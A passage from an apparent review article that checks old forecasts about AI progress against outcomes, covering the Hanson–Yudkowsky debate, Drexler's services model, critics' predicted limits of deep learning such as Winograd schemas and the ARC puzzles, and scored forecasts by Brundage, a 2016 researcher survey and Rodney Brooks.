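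Games provide mixed evidence. The review is right that DeepMind's StarCraft II agent needed human data to start learning, but wrong to say the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which learned by playing against themselves. People still designed the Dota 2 agents' rewards and wrote rules for some of their decisions.

Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge would remain important is *confirmed* for language models, the broadest AI systems so far. He expected AI systems to get that knowledge from a database like Cyc, but language models learned it from text. Yudkowsky's expectation that a good architecture could do without most human knowledge holds for board games and is *undecided* for broader systems. Sutton's forecast that systems that learn from experience will supersede language models is also *undecided*, because he set no deadline.

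### Drexler's specialised services

Both Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how a broadly capable AI would come into existence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, Drexler questioned whether it would be a single system at all:

1. People want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a part. A system can do such a job with limited time and resources and without long-term goals of its own.
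2. AI research also consists of such jobs. Automating them one at a time could greatly speed up progress without any system redesigning itself.
3. If one of the available services is developing new services, the whole collection can eventually handle any task that a single general system could.
4. Developers can therefore get general abilities without building a general agent.

Drexler's view allows for general techniques. He could accept that neural translation would replace systems with hand-written grammar and still expect a dedicated surgical system to be a better product than a general intelligence asked to perform surgery.

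The expectation that each task would have its own system is *refuted* for most language work. A single model now translates, summarises, answers questions and writes programs. Companies that would once have trained a network for each job now send different prompts to the same model. Specialised systems are still used where the data or the required output is unusual, as with protein structures.

Drexler's account of how people would use AI has held up better. Companies sell access to general models as a service, and customers mostly give the models limited tasks, often with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. That part of his account is *confirmed*, although a single general model does the work of many of the services he described. It is *undecided* whether such arrangements will make general agents unnecessary, since developers are also building agents that work on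 long projects with little supervision.

### Gaps between developers

Whether general methods favour a single leader depends on how long a lead lasts. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Neither held others back for long. In May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on the same methods. It won all its games against a group of top professionals.

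Leads in language models have also been short. Google's BERT clearly surpassed OpenAI's GPT about four months after GPT appeared. GPT-3 stayed ahead for longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, estimated in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that it had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, though he noted that companies might have had better unpublished systems.

After GPT-4, the lead changed hands more often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, first place passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in March 2024, back to OpenAI in April and to Google in August. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the gap between the first and tenth models on that site had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% within a year. But votes on short conversations are a rough measure and may hide larger differences on difficult work.

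Open models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly abilities spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its index of many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The methods differ, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much. The benchmarks also don't cover models that companies keep to themselves.

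Hanson predicted that AI architectures would converge as the field matured, making improvements easier to share. Yudkowsky expected differences in architecture to keep improvements local. Hanson's prediction is *confirmed*, because most leading language models are transformers and an improvement to the design can also help with speech and images.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts and could not easily exchange them. The 2023 review sided with Hanson, because people routinely reuse pretrained networks and can sometimes combine two by averaging their parameters. Several readers objected that averaging usually requires networks that began training from the same point, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Developers can also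 train one model on another's answers, which passes on some of its abilities without requiring matching parameters. Hanson's prediction is *confirmed* in this limited sense, but nobody can simply merge the knowledge of two independently trained language models.

Hanson's expectation that no team would get very far ahead is *confirmed* for the AI systems built up to October 2026. Yudkowsky's prediction is *undecided*, because it was mainly about what would happen once an AI could greatly improve its own design. But the industry doesn't much resemble the broad market of specialised suppliers that Hanson had in mind. A general architecture is easy to copy, but training the largest models costs so much that only a few companies compete for the lead.

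## Predicted limits of deep learning and how they fared

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Sutton argued about which kind of AI research would be most successful. Other critics, many of them psychologists, doubted that deep learning could acquire certain human abilities, no matter how much data and compute it had. They often backed their claims with tests that the networks of the time failed, which makes the claims easier to check than most. Programs have since passed many of those tests, and much of the debate is now about what passing them shows.

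### Learning from a few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that machines would have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time to learn as people do. Such machines would need causal models of the world, a basic grasp of objects and people's goals, and the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. They expected future neural networks to have some of these built in or to learn them from experience.

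In their Characters Challenge, a machine sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten letter and should then be able, like a person, to recognise other examples, draw new ones, break the letter into strokes and invent similar letters. Networks that read digits about as well as people had trained on 6,000 examples of each digit. In a 2019 progress report, Lake and two co-authors found that networks had become better at recognising a letter from one example, partly because researchers had made the test easier, but had improved much less at the other tasks. No laboratory appears to have published scores for a current general-purpose model on the full set of tasks, so this challenge is *undecided*.

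The other challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning program, trained for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours. Two of Lake's co-authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

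MuZero later far exceeded the human score at Frostbite, after more than ten years' worth of play. EfficientZero, a 2021 program derived from MuZero, had two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was above the human level, but at Frostbite it scored less than a tenth of the professional's score.

A reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite with years of other experience, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines should therefore bring prior knowledge to new tasks too. Their claim is *confirmed*, because the programs that now learn unfamiliar games in a few moves are pretrained language models. It is *undecided* whether those models contain the causal theories Lake and colleagues had in mind.

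### Combining known parts in new ways

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether recurrent networks could understand a newly learned word in new combinations, as a person who learns the verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Its test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

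They trained 180 variants of recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The difficulty depended on how they divided the commands:

| Commands left for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

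The training data may explain the difference between "turn left" and "jump". The action LTURN appeared in many contexts, because commands such as "walk left" also produce it, whereas JUMP appeared only by itself. After training with eight examples that combined "jump" with other words, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 examples it was 88.4%. Even networks that performed well made strange mistakes, such as one that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

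Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules, and that this probably contributed to their need for so much data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that their SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a recurrent network that processes syntax and meaning separately did substantially better on the test. Convolutional networks also improved on the original results, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

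In 2022 researchers at Google got a version of GPT-3 to solve at least 99% of SCAN, including the long sequences, with 14 examples in the prompt. The examples showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in turn. With ordinary worked examples, it solved only 16% of the long sequences. The model may have seen the answers in training, since SCAN had been on the web for years, but if it had just memorised them, its score should not have depended so much on the prompt. Training on web text did make the test easier, though, because that text shows how people use words like "jump" and "twice".

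Lake and Baroni ran a stricter test themselves in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to work out each meaning from a few examples. Its error rate was under 1% on SCAN's new combinations of words, but it failed completely on the longer sequences. The idea that neural networks cannot combine words systematically is therefore *refuted*, though Lake and Baroni had originally tested only the recurrent networks of 2017.

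### Marcus's concerns

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten concerns about deep learning. He qualified nine of them with "thus far", so they mostly describe its state in 2018. His forecasts were that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that reaching human-like flexibility would require other techniques alongside it.

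*Data hunger.* Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can apply the word at once, but he argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands or more examples. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used nearly all of them sensibly in a sentence. The claimed limit on learning a new task is *refuted*, though the pretraining that made this possible takes far more text than any person reads.

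*Limited transfer.* Marcus cited an agent that played the Atari game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle slightly. He also cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading comprehension test. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Pretraining has since produced wide transfer in language, but distractions still cause errors. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems, such as a remark in a problem about kiwis that some were smaller than average. The accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell by 17.5 percentage points, and some small models fell by more than 60.

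*Reasoning.* Marcus wrote that no deep-learning system could draw open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy. He thought some everyday questions were outside the method's scope, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Current chatbots answer such questions easily, so the prediction is *refuted* for everyday knowledge.

*Reliability.* Marcus wrote that networks did well on most cases but were easily fooled on others. One mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. He noted that nobody had found a robust solution in four years of research. By 2024, a network using the best published defence could classify small photographs with about 94% accuracy, which fell to about 74% when an attacker altered them almost invisibly. Language models have a related problem in that they sometimes state falsehoods as fact. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of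 September 2026, does so 4.2% of the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus's description still holds, although errors have become much rarer.

Marcus thought deep learning might be close to hitting a wall. It did not hit one, so that forecast is *refuted*. His claim that deep learning needs other techniques is *undecided*. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they do better when they can write and run ordinary code. Conventional software does help these models, but a neural network writes the code and determines when to use it, whereas critics of deep learning usually proposed a hand-built combination of neural networks and conventional software.

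### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of pairs of sentences, in which the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar does not help identify the right object, and Levesque expected that simple statistics about words would not either. He and two colleagues suggested that anything that got a series of these right would very probably be thinking in the sense that people do.

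At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program answered 58% of the preliminary questions correctly, while the prize required 90%. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 70.7% on a standard set of 273 Winograd schemas, and later that year a model fine-tuned on similar sentences reached 90%. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 with no examples in its prompt.

Programs had met the standard within about eight years, but few researchers concluded that the programs were thinking. Marcus and several colleagues, including both of Levesque's original co-authors, acknowledged the result in a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They took it as a lesson about how hard it is to find a simple test of intelligence. On their account, the expectation that only a program with human-like common sense could pass is *refuted*.

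### Chollet's argument and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, a Google engineer, made a more general argument on the blog of Keras, the deep-learning library he created. In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he distinguished local generalisation, which works only close to the training data, from extreme generalisation, which handles new situations with little or no new data. He thought deep networks could do only the first, and that larger networks trained on more data would not change this. In *The future of deep learning* (2017), he predicted that models capable of reasoning would be more like computer programs and combine neural networks with search and logic.

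Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why impressive results in games did not refute him. A developer can bring a program to almost any level of skill at one task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can therefore play chess well without the general abilities a person needs to learn the game. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

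Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the left grid into the right one, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right within three attempts. Each puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that nobody could practise on them.

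François Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle his ARC test. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a three-month public contest on ARC in 2020. The winning program, which used no neural network, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

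### ARC results from 2020 to 2026

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize, a foundation that runs contests and has published two harder versions of the original test, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complex puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Version | Date | System and conditions | Score |
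|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, within a $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry, at $0.20 a puzzle | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
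| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The scores up to 2024 come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a surprising and important step, and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never had. The 24% comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). It understates what the largest models could do, because the contest limited computing power and gave entrants no access to models on outside servers. Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026.

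ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets only 1%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In September the ARC Prize described it as the median of the players who finished the level, which is easier to match. A change of this kind could hardly explain a rise from below 1% to 62.7%.

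The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, matters much more. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI had built for the model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the ARC Prize's test and 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepts general features that every customer can use, but not software designed for the benchmark.

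*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize foundation, reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This refuted the foundation's expectation that people would remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the benchmark's games. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

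### Passing a test without the ability

Critics often reply that a program has passed a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. This can happen through contamination, when the test questions are in the training data. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the full set and only 2.6 percentage points lower on the questions that OpenAI's check had not flagged, so memorisation explains little of its score.

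A 2024 study of school mathematics had a similar result. Researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both.

A program can also pass by using shortcuts that happen to work on one set of questions. WinoGrande, a 2019 collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style problems, leaves out many that simple word associations can solve. People score 94% on it. GPT-3 scored 70.2% without examples, 18 points below its result on the original schemas, so the critics had a good case in 2020. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples, closing most of the gap with people.

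The later versions of ARC are a more demanding test. The o3 model that OpenAI released publicly in 2025 solved less than 3% of ARC-AGI-2. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. A model can therefore do very well at the original puzzles without being able to learn a new game efficiently. However, the games also require exploration and long-term planning, so the low score does not prove that the model solved the puzzles by some trick.

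Failures in the spring of 2026 suggest that models rely on familiar patterns. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a new game for Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Astra's results are harder to dismiss, because it did well on games that the ARC Prize had not published, so it could not have memorised the answers. The time between a new version and a high score has also shrunk, from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to about five months for ARC-AGI-3. But developers now know what kind of test to expect, and outsiders cannot tell how much a model practised on similar games during training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should control for this kind of experience.

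One small experiment comes closer to what he asked for. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. The training data included the solved examples from the test puzzles, but not the puzzles' answers. The 44% is a self-reported score on the public puzzles, and the same method scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the result holds up, deep learning could make progress on the original test without a large amount of training data.

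### Scale, other changes and what remains

The Winograd schemas are the clearest case of a limit that scale removed. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but it had more than 100 times as many parameters and was trained on much more text. It scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-2 on the schemas without any training for the task. Scale probably also removed the limit on learning a new word from its definition.

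Scaling alone barely improved performance on ARC. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, yet its successor GPT-4o solved only 5% of the puzzles. The large gains began with o3, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid, which may have made the improvement look more sudden than it was. Changes in method, either a better prompt or a different kind of training, also enabled models to handle SCAN's new combinations.

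Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features. Long reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain its performance. Its training and its ability to keep track of earlier work evidently matter a great deal.

Chollet's claim that more data and larger networks would not be enough is therefore *confirmed* for ARC up to 2024. He was also right that search and program-like reasoning would help. Many of the best entries in the 2025 contest repeatedly improved a candidate solution to each puzzle, and Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about each game's rules. But he also expected that most future models would not be differentiable, so developers could no longer train them entirely through the small parameter adjustments used in deep learning. That is *refuted* so far, since the leading models are still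 large neural networks trained this way.

Two limits remain. Models still make confident mistakes and are vulnerable to deliberate attacks, even though they now solve problems far harder than some they get wrong. They also need an enormous amount of text. By a common estimate, a child hears up to 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla trained on roughly 10,000 times as many in 2022.

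## Forecasts with dates and probabilities, and how they scored

At the start of 2017, Miles Brundage published a list of AI forecasts with his percentage confidence in each. He scored most of them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave dates and probabilities for 32 AI milestones. Both sets are just large enough for a Brier score to be informative.

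### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

His most careful forecasts were about Atari games. Researchers put scores from different games on one scale:

score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human tester − random play)

Random play scores 0%, and an agent that equals a professional games tester scores 100%. Brundage plotted the best median score that any single algorithm had reached across several dozen games, then extended the trend with a straight line and an exponential curve. In spring 2016 he used this method to forecast a score of 190–250% for the end of that year. Of two new DeepMind results, one was near the bottom of that range and the other near the top. Brundage then used the same method for 2017.

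| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A 2016 Atari algorithm's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
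| Over 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Better than people on most speech recognition tests | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |

The last column averages 2.3225/11, or about 0.21. Brundage reported 0.22 because his published formula includes a twelfth term, for a transfer learning sub-forecast that he says he left out. Both figures are only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score.

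His confidence was more reasonable than his score makes it look. His probabilities add up to 7.75 expected successes, and he had seven. Even if they had been exactly right, he should have expected a score of about 0.19, because a 60% forecast adds 0.36 whenever it fails.

All four failed forecasts overestimated progress. Brundage had relied on a few optimistic experts for speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, and on the excitement around the subject for transfer learning. He concluded that extending measured trends had worked better. The three forecasts he made that way average 0.12, compared with 0.245 for the other eight. But three forecasts are a very small sample, and a single result settled two of them.

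### Whether extra compute counts

That result was Ape-X's median score of 434%. Ape-X collected experience from many copies of a game at once, and it used far more computing power and play than the systems whose scores Brundage had extrapolated. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped him judge the outcomes, thought that none of the three trend forecasts would have come true at equal compute. The best comparable system, Rainbow, reached a median of 223%.

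Counting those three forecasts as failures would raise Brundage's Brier score to 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. They are *confirmed* as written, since they set no limit on compute. Ignoring compute is sensible when judging a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, because developers buy more hardware. But the 434% is weak evidence of how much the algorithms improved.

Poor reporting also made the forecast about learning from less data hard to judge. Bellemare first assumed that the 2016 algorithm had needed about 320 million frames of play, which would have meant that Rainbow narrowly missed the target. After comparing several papers, he put the figure closer to a billion, which meant that Rainbow met it.

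### "Impressive transfer learning"

Brundage expected "something really impressive" in transfer learning during 2017. He would have accepted any one of four signs:

- a paper in *Science* or *Nature*
- a keynote talk on the achievement at one of two leading conferences
- widespread coverage in the technology press
- agreement by seven out of ten experts, chosen by somebody else, that it was really impressive

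Brundage asked Sebastian Ruder, the NLP researcher, whether anything had met the forecast. Ruder thought most experts would see significant progress, but said the same was true of most areas of deep learning, and doubted that they would agree on a particular achievement. He suggested counting the forecast as a failure, and Brundage did. Brundage later wrote that transfer was a harder problem than he had realised.

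Months later, in July 2018, Ruder himself announced that NLP's "ImageNet moment" had arrived. BERT followed in October and drew wide press coverage. Nobody polled ten experts, but these results very probably meet Brundage's standard, so the forecast is *confirmed late*, by less than a year. Its Brier contribution stays at 0.49 because his 70% was for 2017.

Brundage also gave a 60% chance that progressive networks or elastic weight consolidation would contribute. The successful language models used neither, so that part is *refuted*. He was right that transfer would soon matter, but he expected it to come from methods researchers had developed largely on games.

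### A professional StarCraft player

Brundage made one forecast with a later deadline, giving a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional player of StarCraft, a fast strategy game with hidden information, by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in private matches that December, so the forecast is *confirmed*. DeepMind didn't announce the results until 24 January 2019, so anyone scoring the forecast from public information at the end of 2018 would have marked it as failed.

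The matches used one map and one of the game's three factions, and AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, won a live rematch against a version that had to move the camera around the map, as human players do. Brundage had said that he didn't know how best to define such a match, so these restrictions don't change the verdict. Including this forecast leaves his average at 0.21.

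### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when AI would reach various abilities. Of 1,634 researchers, 352 answered. The survey asked a random subset of respondents, usually 30 to 45 people, about each milestone.

Respondents estimated when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. For half the questions, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and for the rest they gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average reached 50%.

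The wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely this was within ten years. The answers to the most ambitious questions showed a similar gap. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but the full automation of all occupations was 122 years away.

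### Agent57 and the Atari milestone

One milestone was beating professional testers at all Atari games without knowledge specific to any game. The median forecasts were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In March 2020, DeepMind announced Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

Earlier programs had high median scores but failed at a few games. MuZero had a higher median than Agent57, but it beat the benchmark on only 51 games and did no better than random play at Venture. Low scores on a few games barely affect the median, so Brundage's trend line could rise for years without anyone meeting the survey's milestone.

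The hardest games give points rarely or late, and an agent that acts at random may never find any. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, addressed this with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

reward = points from the game + β × novelty bonus

Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing that differ in β and in the weight they give to distant rewards. A separate procedure chooses among them based on which has recently earned the most points. A high β suits games that require long exploration, and a low β suits games where points come quickly.

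Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second, while the human tester had practised for about two hours. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a lot of computation. Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, used better algorithms to cut the requirement to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

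Whether Agent57 met the milestone is debatable. Grace (2020) pointed out in *Atari early* that there are hundreds of Atari games and that the testers were probably not top players. She still thought the task was more likely than not feasible, because the benchmark's makers picked most of its games at random. On that reading, the milestone is *confirmed* and came earlier than most respondents expected.

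How early Agent57 arrived relative to the forecast depends on how the survey answers are combined. The median answers put the even-odds date at 2026, and averaging the curves puts it at 2025. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used the median shape of the curves from the same answers and got late 2033. Only about 40 people had answered the question. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019, only about six months before Agent57, the even-odds date moved to 2024.

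### Scoring the survey

In February 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened. The researchers' answers had implied about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, so their dates were about right on average.

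The experts did less well at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that had happened, would also have scored about 0.21. That would have required knowing the share in advance, but the comparison suggests that the details of the experts' forecasts added little. Rethink Priorities saw more skill, because assigning the experts' dates to the milestones at random gave a worse score, 0.31. But that was a single random draw, and the average over many would be about 0.27.

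The method probably made the experts look worse than they were. Rethink Priorities rounded probabilities down, so a milestone with a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten counted as 10% after five and a half. The score also depends on judgements about which milestones had been met. Rethink Priorities counted the Atari milestone as not met, unlike Zhang and colleagues. Counting it as met would raise the Brier score to 0.24.

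One reader of the assessment suspected that the experts had been lucky. In a similar survey in 2022, researchers estimated that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They gave the same estimate for at least one milestone that AI had already reached.

### The milestones in 2026

The researchers had expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. No full scoring to that date seems to exist, but some of the milestones are clear enough to judge:

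| Milestone | Even-odds year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Win at the top level of poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 but fell short of the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, with no clear match for speed |
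| Transcribe noisy, accented speech like a typical person | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper in 2022, according to Rethink Priorities |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex in 2021 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 2026 | GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek's reported score in 2025 |

Rethink Priorities counted the essay milestone as unmet in February 2023. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 received the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays.

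The Putnam estimate had the largest error. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition. The best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen some of them, but the estimate still looks about 25 years too late. The researchers surveyed in 2019 had already moved this milestone forward by 29 years.

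Rethink Priorities noticed a pattern in these errors in 2023. AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. Pretraining on text helped with writing and programming, but someone still has to collect the data to train a robot to fold shirts. Progress on Angry Birds may have been slow because few large laboratories appear to have tried the game.

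### Brooks's list of January 2018

Rodney Brooks, who replied to "The Bitter Lesson", published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that events would happen "by" or "no earlier than" a given year but didn't give probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories about the end of the deep-learning era. This is loosely *confirmed*, since *MIT Technology Review* suggested in January 2019 that the era might be ending. The era did not end, but his prediction was about press coverage.

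Brooks also expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he counts large language models as that next thing. He had also predicted that the work behind it would already be in print, and the transformer paper dates from June 2017. His timing was very good, but language models are deep neural networks, so they hardly go beyond deep learning. Read literally, the prediction is *undecided* until the end of 2027.

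He expected products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term context and without obvious repetition. Brooks says that language models solved the repetition but still lack a proper memory of past events. Chatbots have been able to save notes about their users since 2024, though, so whether the prediction held depends on what counts as long-term context, and it is *undecided*.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of time. In two of them, he had expected no robots before 2028 that could help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He sees no convincing demonstration of either.

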